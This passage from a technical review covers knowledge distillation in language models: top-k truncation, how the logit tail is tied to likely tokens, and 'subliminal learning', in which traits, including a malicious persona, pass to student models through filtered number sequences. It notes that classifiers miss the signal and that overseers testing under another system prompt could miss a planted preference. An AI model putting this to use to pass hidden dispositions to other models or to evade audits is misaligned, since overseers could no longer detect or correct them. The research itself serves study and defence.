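In the second and third rows, the student seems to copy both the teacher's knowledge and its errors. The last row is the most relevant to the tail, because the teacher helped there even though the right token was not among its ten most likely. Some of this pattern could be an artefact of the sorting. The undistilled model missed some tokens by chance, and any retrained model would tend to do better on those and worse on the ones it got right by chance. Training a second undistilled model with a different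 seed would show how large this effect is.

*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern with smaller models. It used GPT-2 medium to divide web text into portions of increasing uncertainty, then trained GPT-2 small on each, with and without distillation. The distilled students needed fewer steps to reach a given loss on every portion, and the reduction was largest on the most uncertain text.

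These gains need not come from very unlikely tokens. When twenty continuations are all plausible, the one that happens to appear in the training text is a noisy label, and a teacher's distribution averages over that noise. The teacher transfers real information about language, but much of it may concern fairly likely tokens. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, review a similar analysis, in which the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, even if another teacher is more accurate. They attribute the success of distillation to both the similarities between classes and regularisation.

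That reading seems right on the evidence so far. Mason-Williams and colleagues included the uniform-target control but used very small language models, while Lu and Liu used much larger ones without the control. Pretraining one model at the larger scale with a uniform target, and another with shuffled wrong tokens, would greatly help determine how much each effect contributes.

### Why knowledge is a special case

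The probabilities a network gives to wrong answers can contain knowledge because a network that has learned what digits look like will represent similar digits similarly. Its small probabilities therefore reflect the same features that it uses to find the right answer. The missing-3 experiment shows that a student can recover some of those features from the small probabilities, and the nasty-teacher experiment shows that corrupting those probabilities harms the student.

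It is much less clear that a refusal or a value would leave a comparable trace. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.98, a student could learn the refusal from the top answers alone. The ranking of the less likely tokens might reflect why the model refuses, how easily it would give in, or only which words are common in English. Accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities, and nearly all the experiments above measured accuracy or perplexity. The "tha" experiment is the exception because it tracked a habit instead of a skill, but that habit was the teacher's most likely output.

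A test of whether a teacher's unlikely tokens affect refusal would change only those tokens and count how often the teacher's students refuse. Truncated distillation, in which a student language model is trained on only the teacher's most likely tokens, is closer to this test than any experiment with image classifiers.

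## How the tail is tied to the likely tokens

A language model computes the logits of likely and unlikely tokens from the same few thousand numbers, so training a student on only its teacher's most likely tokens never fully separates the head of the distribution from the tail.

### A few thousand numbers behind every logit

At each position, the last layer of the network produces a hidden state $g$, a list of $d$ numbers that encodes what the model has computed from the text so far. The logits follow from it in one step:

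$$z = Ug + b.$$

Here $U$ is a matrix with one row of $d$ numbers for each token, and $b$ is an optional constant for each token. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the token's row by $g$, entry by entry, adds up the products and adds the constant. $U$ and $b$ stay the same once training ends, so only $g$ changes from one position to the next. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in its hidden state. Because the hidden state is so much smaller than the vocabulary, the model can't produce most conceivable distributions, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. To raise one token's logit, the network has to change $g$, which also raises the logits of tokens with similar rows. Some researchers call this link token entanglement.

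Suppose a tiny model has five tokens, a hidden state of two numbers and no constants.

| Token | Row of $U$ | Relative probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 8 | 55.7% |
| B | (1, 0) | 4 | 27.8% |
| C | (0, 1) | 2 | 13.9% |
| D | (−1, 0) | 1/4 | 1.7% |
| E | (−1, −1) | 1/8 | 0.9% |

Someone who knows $U$ but not $g$ can work out the probabilities of the two unlikely tokens from those of the three likely ones. The rows for A and B differ only in their second entry, and A is twice as probable as B, so the second number in $g$ is $\ln 2$. A is four times as probable as C, so the first number is $\ln 4$. Those two numbers give the logits of D and E. With only the probabilities of A and B, the first number would remain unknown, and D could have almost any probability.

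The general argument is the same. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits:

$$\ln p_v - \ln p_r = (u_v - u_r)\cdot g + (b_v - b_r),$$

where $u_v$ is token $v$'s row and $r$ is a reference token. Each token other than the reference gives one linear equation in the $d$ unknown numbers of $g$. It takes $d$ independent equations to find them, and hence $d + 1$ exact log-probabilities. Multiplying the solution by $U$ then gives every other logit. With only $k$ tokens, where $k$ is at most $d$, the hidden state can still vary in at least $d - k + 1$ directions without affecting any of the observed ratios.

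Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, tested this on seven open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, whose hidden state size $d$ ranges from 2,048 to 8,192. They reconstructed the full distribution at 64 positions from the $k$ most probable tokens and measured the reconstruction's KL divergence from the true distribution. With $d + 1$ tokens, the median divergence was below a millionth of a nat for all seven models. The three Qwen3 models first fell below that threshold at exactly $d + 1$ tokens. The two Llama models did so at $d$ tokens, though their error was not yet zero. They could not test smaller values of $k$ on the Gemma models, which compress their logits in a final step.

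Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that two groups had already used this algebra in 2024 to recover models' output layers from their responses to queries. The algebra also lets anyone with access to the teacher store $g$ instead of the logits and reconstruct the exact distribution later. For Qwen3-8B, that takes 8,192 bytes per position instead of about 304,000.

The result requires a list of 4,097 tokens, which already includes most of what anyone would call the tail, so it doesn't mean that a few likely tokens determine the rest. When Khanbayov and Kurban used only the top 256 tokens of Qwen3-1.7B, the reconstruction was off by 0.485 nats. If we hold the relative probabilities of 20 likely tokens fixed in Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state can still move in 4,077 directions. But the other 128,236 logits all depend on those directions, so the network generally can't change one unlikely token's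 logit without changing others. To test whether a disposition is tail-borne, an experimenter can edit the probabilities after the model computes them, but may not be able to train a model to produce the edited distribution itself.

### What top-k distillation leaves free

Researchers usually truncate a teacher's distribution to save space. Peng, Lv and colleagues calculated in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) that storing the full distributions of GLM-4-9B, whose vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, would take 58.6 petabytes for 100 billion tokens of text. Truncation reduced this to about 15 terabytes. In top-k distillation, the student learns only from the teacher's $k$ most probable tokens at each position. The values of $k$ that Khanbayov and Kurban collected from published studies range from 10 to 128. To determine the teacher's distribution, $k$ would have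 to be between 14 and about 500 times as large.

A common version renormalises the kept probabilities of both teacher and student, rescaling each set to add up to 1, then minimises the divergence between them. Renormalisation is meant to account for the missing probability, but the renormalised probabilities depend only on the ratios between kept tokens. Subtracting the same amount from every kept logit moves probability to the omitted tokens without changing those ratios.

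Khanbayov and Kurban illustrate this with a vocabulary of twelve tokens, of which the loss keeps four.

| Student | Kept tokens | Omitted tokens, total | Top-k loss | Full divergence from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the teacher | 0.40, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept logits lowered by ln 6 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.335 nats |

The two students have the same loss, but text sampled from the second would contain omitted tokens three times as often. The full divergence compares how teacher and student divide probability between kept and omitted tokens, and how they divide it within each group, as in Zhao and colleagues' split for image classifiers. The renormalised loss makes only the comparison within the kept group. In the example, the whole error comes from the division between groups and equals $0.8 \ln 2 - 0.2 \ln 3 \approx 0.335$.

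The same thing happens to the gradient. Write $m_t$ and $m_s$ for the teacher's and the student's tail mass, which is the total probability of the omitted tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the gradient with respect to the student's hidden state splits exactly:

$$\nabla L_{\text{full}} = \nabla L_{\text{top-}k} + (m_t \Delta_t - m_s \Delta_s).$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average row of the student's output matrix over the kept tokens minus the average over the omitted ones. $\Delta_t$ weights these averages by the teacher's probabilities, and $\Delta_s$ by the student's. The bracket is zero if the student matches the teacher, but top-k training never computes it, so nothing in the loss pushes the student towards that match.

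With $k$ kept tokens, the loss depends on at most $k - 1$ directions in the student's hidden space and does not change along the others. With Qwen3-8B as teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as student, the loss's measured gradient along those other directions was about $10^{-15}$ of the total, which is rounding error. Tail mass does change along them. The part of its gradient in those directions had 32% of the gradient's full length at $k = 64$ and 0.3% at $k = 1{,}024$.

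The tail mass can still change when its gradient is zero, because the loss doesn't constrain it and all positions share the student's weights. An update that improves the kept tokens at one position also shifts hidden states at others. To measure this effect, Khanbayov and Kurban distilled Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 1B for 500 steps, with six random seeds. The table gives the probability that the student places outside the teacher's top 256 tokens at the end of training. That probability was 0.0496 at the start, and the teacher's was 0.0216.

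| Teacher's targets | Distillation loss only | With ordinary next-token training added |
|---|---|---|
| Top 256 tokens, renormalised | 0.0784 | 0.0542 |
| Full vocabulary | 0.0471 | 0.0468 |

The student trained on truncated targets moved away from its teacher and was still moving away when training stopped. The student trained on full targets moved only slightly closer and finished with more than twice the teacher's tail mass, so full targets did not reproduce the teacher's tail either, at least in a run this short. Adding ordinary next-token training, which most recipes include, reduced the gap between the two students to about a quarter of its size.

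The effect on overall quality was modest. At $k = 64$, the divergence from the teacher on new text ranged from 0.430 to 0.825 nats across three pairs of Qwen3 models. Raising $k$ to 1,024 reduced the worst pair's divergence only to 0.731. The choice of teacher and student therefore mattered more than the truncation, as Khanbayov and Kurban say.

That comparison used existing text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position, and truncating those probabilities could do far more harm. Where the teacher was confident, the final divergence was 0.451 nats with the top 100 tokens and 0.418 with the full vocabulary. Where the teacher was uncertain, it was 4.03 nats with the top 100 tokens and 0.59 with the full vocabulary.

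The proofs assume that the teacher alone determines which tokens to keep, but some on-policy methods choose them differently. For example, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on a version that keeps the student's most likely tokens. When Khanbayov and Kurban kept the top ten tokens of both models, the student's tail mass ended 0.200 away from the teacher's, compared with 0.327 when they kept only the teacher's top ten.

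### Common tokens in the wrong places

Almost the whole vocabulary is in the tail at any position. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) ran 16 texts through the largest GPT-2 model in *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, and only 0.0023% of the token probabilities exceeded 0.01. That is roughly one token per position, since GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Yet the tail's total probability can be substantial. In five teacher models that Khanbayov and Kurban measured, the tokens outside the top 64 held between 3% and 15% of the probability on average.

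Khanbayov and Kurban added up, token by token, the tail mass of the student that had drifted. Most of it was on short word fragments such as "re", "pre", "un" and "de", along with a few common words such as "first" and "over". No rare tokens were among the largest contributors. These fragments begin many different words, so they get some probability in many contexts, but they are seldom the best continuation and often fall just outside the cutoff.

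Zhan, Jing and colleagues found something similar in pairs of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models (*Distillation Traps and Guards*, 2026). They sampled 16 replies to each prompt and calculated how much each token contributed, on average, to the divergence between student and teacher. Common tokens such as "a", "the" and the comma contributed disproportionately when the researchers counted the full vocabulary, but no more than other tokens when they counted each token only at positions where it was among the few most likely. They conclude that most of the divergence comes from common tokens in contexts where those tokens don't belong. They suggest that this happens because models learn a frequency prior, which gives common tokens some probability whatever the context.

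They did not test that explanation directly, and single tokens' contributions to a KL divergence are hard to interpret because some are negative and cancel others. But the explanation fits the word fragments above and the maths problems in *The Direction of Ignorance*, where a weaker preference for frequent tokens led to correct answers. A researcher who compares two models' tails to find a disposition should therefore expect many of the differences to involve common tokens and be unrelated to the prompt. Subtracting each token's average probability on unrelated prompts would remove some of this noise.

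### Whether truncation does harm

Designers of distillation methods disagree about the tail. *BiLD* (2024) discards it as noise and trains the student on differences between the top logits. Kim and colleagues think the usual loss neglects it. They compare three tokens with logits of −1, −4 and 4 to the same tokens with logits of 1, −9 and 6. The second token's probability relative to the top token's falls by a factor of about 1,100, but the two sets of probabilities look nearly identical and produce nearly identical gradients. Their loss matches logit differences between all pairs of tokens, and it outperformed other recent distillation losses in their tests.

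Two studies suggest that truncating the teacher's distribution does little harm. Peng and colleagues distilled GLM-4-9B into a student with 1.9 billion parameters, keeping the teacher's most likely tokens up to 95% of the probability, and at most 100 of them. Varying either limit made little difference to benchmark scores. A limit of 50 tokens did best, and even keeping a single token was better than training without a teacher. But they had no full-vocabulary student for comparison, because storing the targets would have taken too much space. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*. A student that learned from a stored list of the teacher's top 100 tokens had almost the same training loss as one that learned from the full distribution. But a loss on 100 tokens doesn't measure errors in how the student ranks the other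 tokens, so this is weak evidence that the students were equally good.

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, found clear drawbacks when $k$ is small. They trained students with 300 million parameters on web text and measured the students' prediction loss and calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Teacher's targets | Prediction loss | Calibration error |
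|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 3 | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 100 | 2.77 | 1.1% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Most of the damage disappears at the values of $k$ that Peng and colleagues and Ryskulov and colleagues favoured. The apparent damage also depends on how quality is measured. In a larger experiment, a student of 3 billion parameters trained on the teacher's top 50 tokens had a worse prediction loss (2.40) than one trained with no teacher (2.37), and a calibration error of 1.8% instead of 0.3%. Truncation looked nearly harmless on benchmarks, where the same student averaged 57.1, compared with 57.5 for the student with full targets and 55.6 for the student with no teacher.

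The overconfidence comes from a different form of the loss. Anshumann and colleagues and Ryskulov and colleagues truncate the teacher's probabilities but compare them with the student's full distribution, without renormalising either. The gradient for token $v$'s logit is then

$$M q_v - p_v,$$

where $q_v$ is the student's probability, $p_v$ is the teacher's, set to zero for omitted tokens, and $M$ is the total probability of the kept tokens. For an omitted token the gradient is always positive, so training always lowers its logit. The student settles where $q_v = p_v / M$, with the kept tokens too probable and the omitted ones near zero. Renormalising both models leaves the tail mass free to grow, while this version drives it towards zero. Both go by the name of top-k distillation, which may explain some of the disagreement in the literature.

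Anshumann and colleagues also tried several repairs, which help separate the effect of the tail's total probability from the effect of how it is distributed over tokens. With $k = 50$, one repair treated all omitted tokens as a single extra token, so that the student learned their total probability. This reduced the calibration error from 2.2% to 0.4% and the prediction loss from 2.80 to 2.77. Another repair spread the omitted probability evenly over the vocabulary, which also gave a calibration error of 0.4% but raised the loss to 2.85. The total was evidently enough to correct the student's confidence, but predicting text well also depended on which unlikely tokens had the probability.

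Their best method draws tokens at random from the teacher's distribution instead of using a top-k list. An average of 12 distinct tokens per position gave the same loss as the full distribution, 2.75. The angle between the resulting gradient and the full distribution's gradient was 4°, compared with 58° for the top 12 tokens and 30° for the top 300. Random draws match the full distribution on average, whereas a top-k list always omits the less likely tokens.

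This also explains why other repairs work. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping only the top 128 tokens increased the student's loss by 0.11 nats. Giving a 30% weight to ordinary training on the text's actual next tokens, some of which come from the tail, reduced the difference to within 0.01 nats. For on-policy distillation, *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) corrects the bias by adding the token the student sampled.

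### A missing tool call

Average measures can hide the loss of a single important token. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) studied a student based on Qwen3.5-9B that learned from two teachers, one specialised in calling external tools and the other in answering directly. Both teachers supplied only their top 32 tokens. Every tool call opens with a special token. On 500 prompts that needed a direct answer, the direct-answer teacher's top 32 held 99.99% of its probability on average but included the tool-call token only 0.4% of the time. The token's median rank was about 236.

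The student gave the tool-call token too much probability. The answering teacher could have corrected this, but the loss renormalised both models over the kept tokens, so any omitted token had zero gradient. The other teacher ranked the tool-call token first on all 500 prompts that needed a tool. The student was therefore trained directly on when to call a tool but had almost no training on when not to, and it made unnecessary calls on 14.2% of the prompts that didn't need a tool.

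Shen and colleagues then added the missing token, with the answering teacher's exact logit, at every position where the list had omitted it. Unnecessary calls fell to 3.7%, averaged over three seeds. When they instead added an irrelevant token of similar probability, unnecessary calls fell only to 13.25%. Adding the tool-call token at the first position alone hardly helped either (13.5%), because the student made its calls later in the reply. The full correction also reduced the share of necessary calls that the student made, from 91.5% to 79.1%.

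Of the evidence so far, this comes closest to showing that a teacher's tail transmits a disposition, in this case restraint about using tools. It does not show that the restraint was hidden in the tail. The answering teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of the probability, which already implies that a tool call was very unlikely, and renormalising discarded that information. A loss like the one Ryskulov and colleagues use would have lowered the tool-call token's probability without using its logit. The disposition was also easy to see in the student's sampled text, where one in seven such replies contained an unnecessary call.

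Other dispositions can transfer through the likely tokens. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred a planted preference for an animal at every value of $k$ they report, most strongly with the top 5 to 30 tokens.

No single account explains when truncation hurts. Khanbayov and Kurban predicted that it would help where a teacher ranks its unlikely tokens inconsistently. But in stand-ins for three of the disputed settings, the student's divergence from its teacher kept falling as $k$ rose to 4,096, with an improvement of less than 1% beyond 1,024. On perplexity, two Qwen3 students did slightly better with the top 1,024 tokens than with the full distribution (18.34 against 18.62, and 13.75 against 13.88), while a Gemma 3 student did clearly worse (15.42 against 14.28). At a typical position, the Gemma teacher left 1.2% of its probability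 outside the top 1,024, and the Qwen3 teachers about 0.05%. How much probability truncation removes may therefore be a better guide to its effect than $k$, but five teachers are too few to establish that.

### Why the two parts are not separate places

At a single position, anyone who has the output matrix and $d + 1$ exact log-probabilities can calculate the rest of the distribution. So if a disposition can be read from the unlikely tokens, it can also, in principle, be read from a long enough list of likelier ones. Saying that a disposition is "in the tail" means that a short list of likely tokens is not enough to reveal it. How long the list must be depends on the model and on the precision of the log-probabilities.

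The tail and the likely tokens are also connected across positions. A word that is unlikely in one context is likely in another, and the model uses the same row of $U$ for it in both. Truncated distillation removes direct training on the teacher's tail, but the student can still learn something about unlikely tokens from the contexts where they are likely.

Sampled text gives only estimates of the probabilities, both for the likely tokens and for the tail. The relative error in a probability $p$ estimated from $n$ draws is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. For a token with probability 0.5, an error of 1% takes 10,000 draws from the same position. For a token with probability one in a million, even an error of 10% takes 100 million draws. An ordinary conversation supplies one draw at each position. Even the 20 log-probabilities that OpenAI's interface can return are far fewer than the 4,097 needed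 for a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

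## How traits pass through sampled text

A conversation contains only one sample at each position, but a training set can contain hundreds of thousands of samples from the same model. A second model trained on them can acquire a preference that no human reader would find in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported and named this effect. Researchers still disagree about how it works, particularly about how much it depends on unlikely tokens.

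### From teacher to student

In the experiment, researchers give one copy of a language model, the teacher, the system prompt "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. They ask the teacher to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers, and keep only the replies that contain nothing but numbers and separators. They then train a second copy of the model, the student, on about 10,000 of these replies, without the prompt about cats. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, many times each, and count how often it answers "cat".

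Cloud and colleagues found that students named the teacher's favourite animal more often than either the original model or students trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher. The effect also occurred with favourite trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably detect the trait in the data.

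Transfer mostly required a shared base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. Traits did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues makes this condition less surprising. They proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the step can also be neutral, and that the theorem doesn't determine how far the student moves.

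A small image classifier shows the same effect without any language. The teacher learned to recognise digits, but its network also had a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match those extra outputs, yet it then classified more than half of real digits correctly. Unlike the student in Hinton and colleagues' missing-3 experiment, which trained on the teacher's probabilities for "3", this one trained on no digit's probability. Madl repeated the experiment with random noise as the training images, and measured the cosine between the student's first update and the direction the teacher had moved during training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Raising the cosine from 0.012 to 0.042 raised the student's accuracy from 12% to 54% (guessing would give 10%), so updates that point only slightly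 towards the teacher can evidently be enough.

Nature published a version of the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia, the researchers considered the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested simplistic.

### The owl and the number 087

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed an explanation centered on low-probability tokens. It relies on token entanglement, in which raising one token's logit also raises the logits of others. On this account, a prompt to love owls raises the logit of "owl" everywhere, including at positions where the teacher is writing numbers. "Owl" is still far too unlikely to appear there, but entangled numbers such as "087" become slightly more frequent. A student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to write "owl".

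Zur and colleagues found entangled numbers by prompting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love an animal, asking for its favourite animal, and identifying the most probable numbers, which ranked far below the top answer. They then reversed the experiment, and the system prompt "You love the number 23" raised the model's preference for cats from 1% to 90%. This method worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning, and the two methods succeeded and failed on several of the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training data from the original experiments than in the other animals' data.

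Zur and colleagues suggest that the roughly 30,000 numbers in a training set are enough to leak the teacher's small probabilities. This is plausible for the upper part of the tail. Suppose the prompt doubles a number's probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. The expected count in 30,000 draws rises from 30 to 60, an increase several times larger than the chance variation of five or six. For a number with a probability of one in 100,000, the expected count would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, too small a change to detect from that number alone.

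Zur and colleagues also tested the role of low-probability tokens directly by having a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano sample only tokens with a probability of at least 5%. The rate at which students acquired the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%. They conclude that low-probability tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it. That contribution is hard to interpret because a request for arbitrary numbers has hundreds of acceptable answers. A teacher that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 numbers would give each of them 0.1%, so a 5% threshold can remove ordinary choices along with strange ones.

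Other evidence suggests that a preference can transfer without entangled numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that the preference still transferred when Simon Schrodi and colleagues excluded these numbers from the training data. Blank and colleagues add that a simple link between two tokens doesn't explain why the student never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. If training had only raised the logit of "cat", the student should have become more likely to give that answer too.

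Madl found strong causal evidence for entanglement, though in a different setting. He trained teachers to favour a single token, such as "seven", and trained students to match the teacher's distribution on random text with "seven" left out of the loss. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the student's probability for "seven" on new prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. The tokens whose logits rose most included "eight", "nine" and "six", whose rows in the output matrix are similar to the row for "seven". When Madl changed the row for "seven" to remove its overlap with those neighbours, the probability fell below 0.001. An equally large random change had no effect. Leaving the 100 nearest neighbours out of the training loss also lowered the probability, from 0.49 to 0.03, but it stayed at 0.49 when he instead left out 100 random tokens of similar frequency.

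These neighbours are related in meaning, so the result is easier to explain than a link between owls and 087. It also doesn't depend on the tail of the teacher's distribution. When students trained only on the teacher's most likely token at each position, the omitted token's probability still reached 0.51, compared with 0.55 when they trained on full distributions. In a version closer to the original experiment, with a favourite digit and number sequences, the preference transferred and depended on entanglement, but the digit's average probability reached only 0.017. Madl doesn't claim that entanglement is the main route for such preferences.

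### The few tokens that differ

Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the preference transferred when students trained only on divergence tokens, and transferred more weakly when the researchers left those tokens out. The preference still transferred when the teacher generated its text by greedy decoding.

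Greedily decoded text can transmit a small bias because the bias sometimes changes which token is most likely. Suppose a teacher gives "4" a probability of 0.36 and "6" a probability of 0.34. A prompt that raises the odds of "6" over "4" by 10% makes "6" the top choice, so the teacher writes "6" instead of "4". If the probabilities were 0.90 for "4" and 0.05 for "6", the same shift would leave the text unchanged. Under greedy decoding, divergence tokens therefore tend to occur where two likely tokens, both in the head of the distribution, are nearly tied.

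Divergence tokens are also sparse in ordinary prose. *Imprinting* (2026) compared two teachers based on Qwen3-32B, one that avoids harm and one that accepts it, and found that these tokens made up about 2% of positions in their responses. The harm-avoiding teacher's divergences were concentrated on function words, such as articles and prepositions, while the harm-accepting teacher's divergence rate was highest on content words. A reader looking for the trait in content words would therefore miss much of the harm-avoiding teacher's signal.

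Liu and colleagues measured the bias in every token instead of only where it changes the choice. They define the preference gap of a reply $r$ to a prompt $p$ as

$$G(p,r) = \ln P(r \mid s_{\text{biased}}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln P(r \mid s_k, p),$$

where $s_{\text{biased}}$ is the system prompt with the trait and the $s_k$ are $K$ neutral prompts. A positive gap means that the trait prompt makes the reply more probable. The gap is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own share, which can be positive or negative.

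In number sequences of roughly 40 tokens from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the five tokens with the largest shares made up 67% of the total absolute gap for an owl preference and 71% for a malicious persona. If the shares had followed a bell curve around zero, the top five would have made up only about 30%, so the signal is unusually concentrated. This supports the divergence-token account, although the five tokens may not all be at positions where the top choice changes.

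Despite this concentration, Tang and colleagues found that a large part of the signal was in which numbers a biased teacher favoured overall, rather than in their exact order. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then replaced every number in the training data with a random draw from those frequencies, independent of the prompt and of the other numbers. Across four traits and three versions of Pythia-160M, students trained on the new numbers still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference that the original sequences transmitted. Tang and colleagues also found that, over the course of the models' pretraining, subliminal learning became stronger as the teacher's choice of first number became less varied, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend mainly on rare numbers.

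### A direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They focused on the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it talk like a pirate. They hypothesize that the system prompt acts mostly like a steering vector, and that training on the teacher's text installs a similar vector in the student.

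To calculate the teacher vector, they ran the original model on the same prompts with and without the trait and averaged the difference in its activations:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at the marker that opens the model's reply, $x$ is a prompt, and "ref" stands for the original model. The student vector compares the student with the original model, both under the neutral prompt:

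$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

During training, the student's activations moved steadily in the direction of the teacher vector. The activations of a control student, trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with that vector.

Blank and colleagues tested in four ways whether these vectors cause the transfer. When they removed the teacher vector while a prompted teacher wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a teacher that had no trait prompt, students did acquire the trait. Adding the student vector to the original model made it express the trait without any training. Restoring the student's activations to the original model's values only along that vector removed more than half of the trait.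 The researchers used different layers and strengths for different tests, so the effects may be close to the largest obtainable. They acknowledge that a single vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

The hypothesis also explains why preferences for some animals don't transfer. Across 16 animals, the more strongly the teacher vector could make the original model prefer an animal, the more often the student acquired the preference (correlation 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the model's stated favourite, and the students didn't acquire the preference. Students also learned to imitate random vectors, which correspond to no recognisable trait. Training on a steered model's text seems to pass on the steering whatever the vector represents, and a preference appears only when the vector represents one.

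A vector can change both number sequences and animal preferences because it affects many computations. Some of its effects are meaningful, such as a liking for cats, and others are accidents of one network's weights, such as a slightly higher frequency of certain numbers. Filtering removes text that shows the meaningful effects but leaves the accidental ones. A student with the same weights can reproduce the accidental effects most easily by shifting its activations along the same vector, which also produces the meaningful effects.

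The same numbers don't correspond to the same vector in another model. Students based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named cats 67.7% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher with the same base, compared with 2.0% for the original model. For students based on four other sizes of Qwen2.5, training on the same numbers changed the rate by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo, a family from a different developer, failed in both directions for cats and tigers, and the only increase for dogs was 1.3 points.

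Related traits can spread together. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers with different favourite colours. A student's preference for colours related to its teacher's favourite often rose too, sometimes by more than its preference for the favourite itself. This is consistent with a vector that represents several colours, but entanglement between the words for similar colours could produce the same pattern.

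### The LoRA dispute

Most of these experiments train the student with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices that the student learns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and limits how many independent directions the correction can have. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and has no such limit.

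Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran about 10,000 experiments and found that the effect peaks at an intermediate LoRA rank and disappears with full fine-tuning. The best rank depended on the animal and was 8 for cats but 64 or more for eagles. Transfer also depended on the student having the same system prompt in training and testing, even though the prompts don't mention animals. The default prompt introduces the model as Qwen, and another introduces it as ChatGPT. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. The original model mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

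| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

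The rates in the third row are above 8.9%, but they probably don't show transfer. Students trained with no system prompt scored almost the same when tested with the ChatGPT prompt, which suggests that the prompt itself makes wolves more popular. A matching prompt doesn't guarantee transfer either. Students of a cat-loving teacher hardly ever mentioned cats, even with the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing.

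Nief and colleagues traced this dependence to particular positions. Students showed most of the preference when the LoRA correction was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little when it was active everywhere except there. The student apparently attached the teacher's bias to words present throughout its training. An overseer who tests such a student under a different system prompt could therefore miss the preference, no matter how many replies they sample.

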